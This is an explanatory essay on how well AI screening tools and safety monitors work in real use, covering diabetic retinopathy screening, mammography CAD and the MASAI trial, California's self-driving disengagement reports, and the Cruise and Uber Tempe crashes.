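Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the images away for grading, which could take ten weeks.

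Google Health's deep-learning system could detect diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result within ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject photographs below a certain standard. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* reports that conditions in the clinics made this standard hard to meet.

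Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses also lost time retaking photographs, and slow internet connections delayed the uploads. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

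The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every patient with such an image (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

The system's accuracy in live use was good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system had 91% recall and a 4.6% false-alarm rate, compared with 85% and 4.5% for the retina specialists who checked its work in the clinics. The confidence interval for the system's recall is 87% to 95%, about the width expected from 200 patients with the disease, so the estimate is less certain than the size of the study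 suggests.

Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance, apparently this one. If so, the nurses' frustration and the high accuracy come from the same deployment. The study excluded patients whose eyes nobody could photograph and those already diagnosed with severe disease. The second exclusion probably made the test harder by removing obvious cases. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, for eye disease, ungradable images or poor vision, so the specialists' extra workload was probably larger than a 4.6% false-alarm rate suggests.

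### Why leaving out ungradable images flatters a score

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The system rejects the photographs of 200 people, 25 with the disease and 175 without. Among the rest, it flags 69 of the 75 people with the disease and 29 of the 725 without it. Its accuracy depends on what happens to the 200 people whose photographs it rejected.

| Patients with rejected photographs | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
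|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 92% | 4% | 70% |
| All referred to a specialist | 94% | 23% | 32% |
| None examined further | 69% | 3% | 70% |

A developer who reports only the first row has tested the system on the easier patients. A clinic also has to decide what to do with the others, who become either extra referrals or possible misses. The automatic referrals in Thailand correspond to the second row. If many of those patients never reach the specialist, the results move towards the third row.

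In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems on stored photographs from about 200,000 consecutive screening visits in north-east London. Human graders had found disease that needed a referral at 24,479 visits and had judged the images from another 5,622 (calculated by subtraction) ungradable. Without the ungradable visits, the systems' recall ranged from 84% to 99%. When the researchers counted those visits as ones the systems should flag, since the patients need a specialist's attention, recall fell for all eight systems, to between 75% and 98%.

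The largest drop was for a system called MONA, from 84% to 75%. These figures imply that MONA flagged only about 36% of the visits that human graders had judged ungradable, and passed the rest as free of disease. Passing ungradable images is worse than rejecting too many, because nobody would know to look again. MONA's recall fell from 76% to 59% among patients aged 75 or over, but only from 90% to 87% among those under 30. Older people more often have cataracts or small pupils, which obscure the retina, so leaving out ungradable images hides poor performance in the group where it is most common.

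Another system, EyeArt, lost less than half a percentage point. But it flagged 40% of patients who didn't need a referral, compared with 14% for MONA, so part of its advantage came from flagging more patients overall.

The London results were still encouraging. All eight systems caught at least 95% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 14% to 70%, which would be too high if every alarm meant a hospital visit. Under the proposed use, however, an alarm would only send the image to a human grader. Rudnicka and colleagues estimate that graders would have 26% to 77% fewer images to review.

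But only eight of the 25 invited companies took part, and the researchers suggest that some of the others may have feared poor results. Running software on stored images also can't show problems with cameras or staff. London's clinics dilate patients' pupils before taking photographs, and only about 3% of visits were ungradable, but other clinics have found it harder to get usable photographs. The retina specialist Jennifer Lim, commenting in The Hospitalist on an AI screening project in Temple University's primary care clinics, said that "implementation is the rub of AI". The project showed that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training.

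### Computer-aided mammography

Before deep learning, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising studies on test sets. These early studies took place in laboratories and measured whether the software marked the cancers on selected mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

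Marking a cancer is only useful if the radiologist acts on the mark. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD would reveal one additional cancer per 1,000 women screened. It would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images. The radiologist would have to take the one useful mark seriously while dismissing thousands of others, which is very different from reading a test set full of cancers.

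Early studies of CAD in practice disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes two conflicting ones. In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, found no improvement in accuracy. In 2008, Gromet's group reported that CAD improved a single reader's sensitivity while only slightly increasing the number of women called back for more tests.

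Fenton's team studied 43 facilities in three states, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. The table shows results at those seven.

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms flagged for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Recall | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Precision | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

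The increases in false alarms and biopsies are too large to be chance. The increase in the share of cancers detected could easily be chance, because only 156 of the mammograms taken after adoption were from women who developed cancer within a year. The team estimated that CAD led to 157 callbacks and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. Some of those additional cancers may have been ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that often grows slowly.

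Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 129,807 that they had read without it. Radiologists caught 85% of cancers with CAD and 87% without, and the detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 in both groups. The false-alarm rates were nearly equal, at 8.4% and 8.6%. The evidence that CAD causes unnecessary callbacks therefore comes from Fenton's results and a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies that Lehman and colleagues cite. There is stronger evidence that CAD has no clear benefit, since neither large US study found one, and excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

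CAD may even have caused some misses. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it found 83% of cancers with CAD and 90% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, but it has a plausible explanation. In an earlier laboratory study, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it, perhaps because they took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

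### The MASAI trial

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether modern AI could take over part of that work. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

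The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Early results showed a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected, as ICT&health reported in *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the AI-supported readers missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the results.

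| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI raised the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI narrowly passed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which is too strong because the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, but Gommers and colleagues report that comparison only descriptively.

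The improvement in recall is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the recall figures, they imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So screening with AI found roughly 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others would presumably have turned up at the next screening round, some might never have caused harm, and chance may account for part of the difference. All of them count as successes when recall is calculated. The interval-cancer rate is a better guide to whether women benefited, and it is safe to conclude that AI saved a great deal of work without making screening much worse on that measure.

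### What the approval studies lacked

MASAI and the Thai accuracy study enrolled people as they came for screening, with the usual base rate and mix of clear and doubtful images. This avoided the spectrum bias of a hand-picked test set. Both studies tested the software together with the people who used it. MASAI also followed the women long enough to count missed cancers.

These features make a study's result credible, even when the result is that the monitor doesn't help. The US studies of CAD also used routine patients and cancer registries, and they found no clear benefit. Modern software is probably better at reading mammograms, and in MASAI it also had a different job. CAD gave American radiologists more marks to check on every image, while the Swedish system was also used to choose which mammograms a second radiologist would read. The trial compared whole procedures, so its results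 don't separate the effect of better software from the effect of using it better.

### What a randomised trial adds

An accuracy study compares a monitor's output with the correct answers, while a randomised trial compares what happens to people with and without the monitor, including the effects of alarms that staff ignore or misunderstand. Random assignment also makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. A change in the definition of the disease or an epidemic during the trial affects both groups. Fenton's team did not use random assignment, and women at facilities that never adopted CAD were older and had denser breasts than women at facilities that did.

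Trials also show the benefit of a monitor that looks bad because it works. In the earlier septic-shock example, a comparable ward without the monitor would have had 80 cases of shock instead of 40. A hospital group could run such a trial by switching on sepsis alerts in randomly chosen wards and comparing deaths there with those in the other wards.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of the older software that compared one reader using CAD against two readers. Because of this comparison, the trial could test whether CAD can replace a second radiologist, but not whether it helps a radiologist who already works alone, as most in the US did.

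The main obstacle is the number of cases a trial needs. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women and observed about 175 interval cancers, and its result was still compatible with both a 35% reduction and an 18% increase in interval cancers. If an outcome occurred in 1 case in 100,000, a trial would need about 17.5 million cases to observe as many events. For very rare harms, a trial may have to measure a more common outcome instead, such as staff time or less serious incidents. Developers may also have replaced the software before the results are available, and a trial of one version in one country is weaker evidence about the next version.

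### How screening programmes learn what they missed

Mistakes in breast screening tend to be discovered, unlike those of most monitors. A biopsy usually shows whether a flagged woman has cancer. A missed cancer often grows until it causes symptoms, and a registry then records the diagnosis, which researchers can link to the earlier mammogram. By contrast, a network intrusion that a detector misses may never be discovered.

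Even these labels depend on how long researchers follow the women. The US studies counted cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram, while MASAI followed women for about two years. Researchers find more missed cancers when they follow women for longer, so the gap between the 84% recall in Fenton's study and the 74% for standard reading in Sweden doesn't show that American radiologists were better.

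The eye screening studies are further from measuring a true outcome. Rudnicka and colleagues used the final human grade as the correct answer, although they cite evidence that graders miss 2% to 4% of cases needing referral. If software detects disease that the graders missed, the study counts it as a false alarm. The Thai study used a stronger standard, a panel of retina specialists, but it too measured agreement about photographs and did not track patients' sight. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on that study, called several of the expected benefits, including more patients following up on referrals, "implied but unproven". It also pointed out that a correct referral achieves little if the local health system has no specialist to treat the patient.

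## Disengagement reports from self-driving tests

A small fleet of self-driving test cars has too few crashes to show how often its safety monitors miss a hazard. From 2014, California also made companies report disengagements, which are much more common events in which a test car stops driving itself and a person usually takes over. People informally ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. This ranking was a poor guide to danger because a disengagement is an alarm, and the number of alarms depends on the monitor as well as on the hazard.

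### Two monitors in one count

A test car normally has two monitors. Its software checks the driving system for faults, and a safety driver watches the road and the car's behaviour. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the state's old definition of a disengagement, which covered both monitors. A disengagement occurred when the car detected a failure of its own technology, or when safety required the driver to take immediate control. For cars with nobody at the wheel, it occurred when safety required someone to deactivate the technology.

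Adding up these alarms gives the wrong ranking if the monitors differ. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 10 | 30 |
| Dangerous situations that led to a takeover | 9 | 15 |
| Dangerous situations that the monitors missed | 1 | 15 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 41 | 5 |
| Total disengagements | 50 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 5,000 |

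Company B's record looks two and a half times better than Company A's, although Company B's cars got into three times as much danger and its monitors missed half of it. Company A's record looks worse mainly because its drivers are cautious. Safety drivers do miss real hazards, as in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which the next section describes.

A false alarm from a self-driving car's own fault detection can cause a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The Assembly's paper quotes an account of the federal investigation, which traced the shutdown to tiny rounding differences in the software. A diagnostic function could mistake such a difference for an error in the car's location and switch off the driving system.

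### The California scheme from 2014 to 2026

In 2012 California passed a law allowing tests of self-driving cars on public roads, and in 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for tests with a safety driver. In April 2018 it added permits for driverless testing and for deployment, which lets a company charge the public for rides. Every company with a testing permit had to report its test miles each year, along with its disengagements and the reasons for each one.

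In the last full reporting year, from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, test cars covered more than 9 million miles, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Nearly half of those miles, about 4.2 million, were driverless, with no safety driver, the monitor the scheme was originally designed for.

On 28 April 2026, the DMV announced the approval of new rules that abolish disengagement reports (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed failures with precautionary and routine takeovers.

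### Why miles per disengagement predicted so little

Companies had much discretion over what to count. The DMV's explanation describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, even a routine one, but the legal definition covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. A company that followed the broad reading would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the narrow reading, even if their cars drove identically.

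The choice of roads also matters. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes benchmarks for human drivers in the areas where its cars operate. They are 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. If disengagements vary with road difficulty in a similar way, a company could more than double its miles per disengagement by moving its tests from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

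The reports also left out the most mature service, Waymo's, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo was the only company with such a permit and drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. A ranking of companies by their disengagement reports would therefore not have reflected how Waymo's cars behaved in commercial service.

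Even a perfect count of takeovers would provide little information about the most common type of crash, because a safety driver can seldom prevent it by taking over. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis of California crash reports from 2014 to 2017. In most of those crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, usually when the test car was stationary or nearly so. The Assembly's paper reports that rear-end collisions made up 58% of crashes from 2018 to 2022.

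These problems get worse once a company cares about its score. Miles per disengagement is a proxy, a measure that stands in for something harder to observe. Proxies often work well until people have a reason to influence them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company can improve its record by fixing its software, as intended, but it can also choose quieter streets, classify fewer takeovers as necessary for safety, or tell its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Waiting longer is the most worrying of these because it makes the tests more dangerous.

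This can happen without cheating, because managers who sincerely believe their drivers are too nervous might give the same instruction. The DMV warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but they contained some of the few public figures that seemed to allow a comparison.

### The measures that replaced disengagements

The new rules replace the single count with several narrower ones. The starting dates below apply to testing permits and come from the legal text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

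| Report | What counts | Permits covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, deployment | 120 days after the rules take effect |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless testing, deployment | 120 days after the rules take effect |
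| Hard braking | See the definition below | Testing only | 120 days after the rules take effect |
| Miles travelled | Miles in autonomous mode | Testing, deployment | 120 days after the rules take effect |
| Crashes | Any crash that federal rules require companies to report | Testing, deployment | When the rules take effect |
| Noncompliance notices | A police officer alleges a traffic violation | Testing, deployment | 1 July 2026 |

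If the rules took effect on the day of their approval, the 120 days ended on 26 August 2026. The Assembly's paper says that police could issue noncompliance notices from 1 January 2026, but the legal text gives 1 July.

A hard-braking event is one in which the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and its deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The car must also be in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This definition removes most of the discretion, because no driver or manager has to judge whether the braking was necessary. The measure is also relevant to rear-end collisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over complaints of inappropriate hard braking and closed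 the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

Immobilisation reports cover a type of failure that the DMV had known about only from social media and news reports. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. One emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes.

The new system is better, but some of the old problems remain. Companies may no longer leave out a system failure because a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless, but someone still has to decide whether there was a malfunction. If a safety driver takes over because a fully working car has misjudged a cyclist, the error may not count as one. Hard braking could also become a target, because a company applying for a driverless testing permit must submit its braking events from the previous year and so has a reason to make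 its cars brake more gently. That would be an improvement if the cars anticipated hazards earlier, but harmful if they braked too softly in an emergency.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had one of the better disengagement records in California. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its findings with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

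The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a traffic light. After it turned green, the pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

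| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The paths that the Cruise car predicts for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but its software doesn't consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, and afterwards recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
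| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detection registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The Cruise car stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a restricted mode that brings it gradually to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

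The human driver caused the accident and fled. But Exponent found that the Cruise car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

The more serious failure came after the impact. The car was supposed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact but stay where it was after a frontal collision with a person, so its collision detection system had to classify the crash. The system relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to locate objects immediately before contact. The pedestrian was so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the sensors. According to Exponent's report, as quoted by The Autopian, the sensors detected only her raised leg, "bent up and out toward the adjacent lane". The system apparently placed the contact at the side of the car for this reason, so the car pulled over.

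The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and might have continued for 100 feet if one of its front wheels had not started to spin against her body. Software that monitored the wheels detected the slip and limited the car's movement, without identifying the cause. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving.

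Exponent found no hardware or software faults. Koopman describes the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning that the parts worked as designed but the design could not cope with the situation. Fault detection cannot catch this kind of failure because nothing has malfunctioned.

Safety drivers probably couldn't have revealed the problem either. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A safety driver would presumably have taken control after a collision, before the car could pull over by itself. Even if Cruise reported its disengagements honestly, its record could therefore have contained almost no information about what its cars would do after hitting someone.

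Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. It told NHTSA that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path, and that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. By then the DMV had withdrawn Cruise's driverless permits, after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by not showing officials the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

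### How many miles would prove a car safe

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to be a practical test. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the death rate after n miles without a death is 3/n. Setting this bound equal to the 2013 rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their study. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far, and a single death would greatly increase the distance required.

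Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the same calculation for that rate requires about 4 million miles without an injury.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out while defending the RAND argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion. But developers update their software frequently and expand into new cities. Strictly speaking, each change restarts the count of miles, although it would be silly to ignore all the miles driven before a minor update.

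Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even zero deaths would barely be distinguishable from the human average, and Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

Crash records are even less informative before a service opens. California now requires companies to test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a driver before testing them without one. Even if those miles were crash-free, they would be compatible with a rate of 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes in the cities where Waymo operates. Regulators at that stage have little choice but to use proxies and the company's argument for why its design is safe.

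### Crash rates of driverless cars

Once a large fleet is in service, researchers can compare its crashes directly with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a recent peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports are public.

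The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years, according to Collision Repair Mag. This is a 68% reduction, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% due to chance variation in the 64 crashes.

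The IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes to count because companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Jang used a language model to apply a written version of this standard and classified 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61% below the human rate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the researchers' exact threshold.

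The benchmark makes a bigger difference in individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's figures to June 2026 show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different periods. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and raises it to account for unreported injury crashes. Without that increase, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

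Injuries may be lower partly because driverless cars are often empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and that this explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in the share that injured someone. Waymo makes the good point that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common than the benchmark.

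Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving recent models, which tend to have better safety equipment.

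The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, which dominated California's early test reports. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the benchmark and about half of all their injury crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

None of these studies includes a comparable crash rate for every company, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Cruise vehicles accounted for 50 of the 159 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS sample, but without Cruise's mileage, IIHS could not tell whether its crash rate was high or low. California's new mileage reports should supply the missing data for companies that test or operate there.

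## Emergency braking and driver-attention monitors on the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left plenty of time to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had weakened several safeguards, one of them because of false alarms.

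### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected the woman, and it hit her at 39 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | The safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects the woman, and the software places her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software assumes she is stationary |
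| 4.2 | Vehicle | It again assumes she is stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | It predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | The prediction alternates too |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It assumes she is stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | It predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
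| 1.2 | Bicycle | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | A warning sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed, so each new label caused it to treat the woman as a new object with no known direction of movement. It then predicted her path from the label: vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and unknown objects would stay put. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

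Uber deliberately included the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, for cases where avoiding a collision would require very hard or very sudden braking. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real, and the safety driver had a chance to take over, although no sound alerted the driver. Uber told investigators it had worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only reduce the force of the impact, the car sounded a warning and slowed gradually.

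Removing the delay alone would not have slowed the car much before impact, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within that limit, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. With the higher limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph.

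### Four safeguards that depended on one person

| Safeguard | How Uber weakened it | Uber's reason | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's automatic braking | One-second delay, and no hard braking just to soften an impact | False alarms | The safety driver |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Switched off while Uber's system drove | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Uber's braking and the safety driver |
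| A second person in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | A tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more cars | One safety driver |
| A camera facing the driver | Supervisors rarely checked the video | None recorded | The driver's own discipline and reports from colleagues |

Volvo's braking system might have prevented the death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

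The safety driver had also passed a staged test. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included motorised dummies on a closed course, a written test and a driving test. She had since completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

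The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Drivers on a training course expect a dummy to appear, but Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so a driver there had little reason to expect an emergency on any particular lap. Uber had identified 18 drivers who broke its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos.

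Each of these decisions looks less reckless if the other safeguards are assumed to work. The software could wait a second because an alert human was supposed to be watching, and Uber could remove the second person because the first supposedly had an easier job. Nobody seems to have checked how likely all the safeguards were to fail together.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had dropped the delay, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. It had also fixed the radar interference, so Volvo's braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. But it was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

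### Unneeded braking in production cars

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking have the same problem. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating 1.73 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking* (2022).

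In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall. By then the investigation covered about 3 million cars, and Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, along with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA later opened another engineering analysis of 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports of unneeded braking, three crashes and eight injuries.

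That is about one complaint per 1,000 cars in the first group and one per 600 in the second. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, because many drivers whose car brakes needlessly once will never report it, and others may complain about justified braking. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits, according to the regulator's summary in *Honda Preliminary Evaluation PE22003*. The tenfold rise in complaints between 2022 and 2024 may also reflect publicity, more driving and the larger number of cars under investigation.

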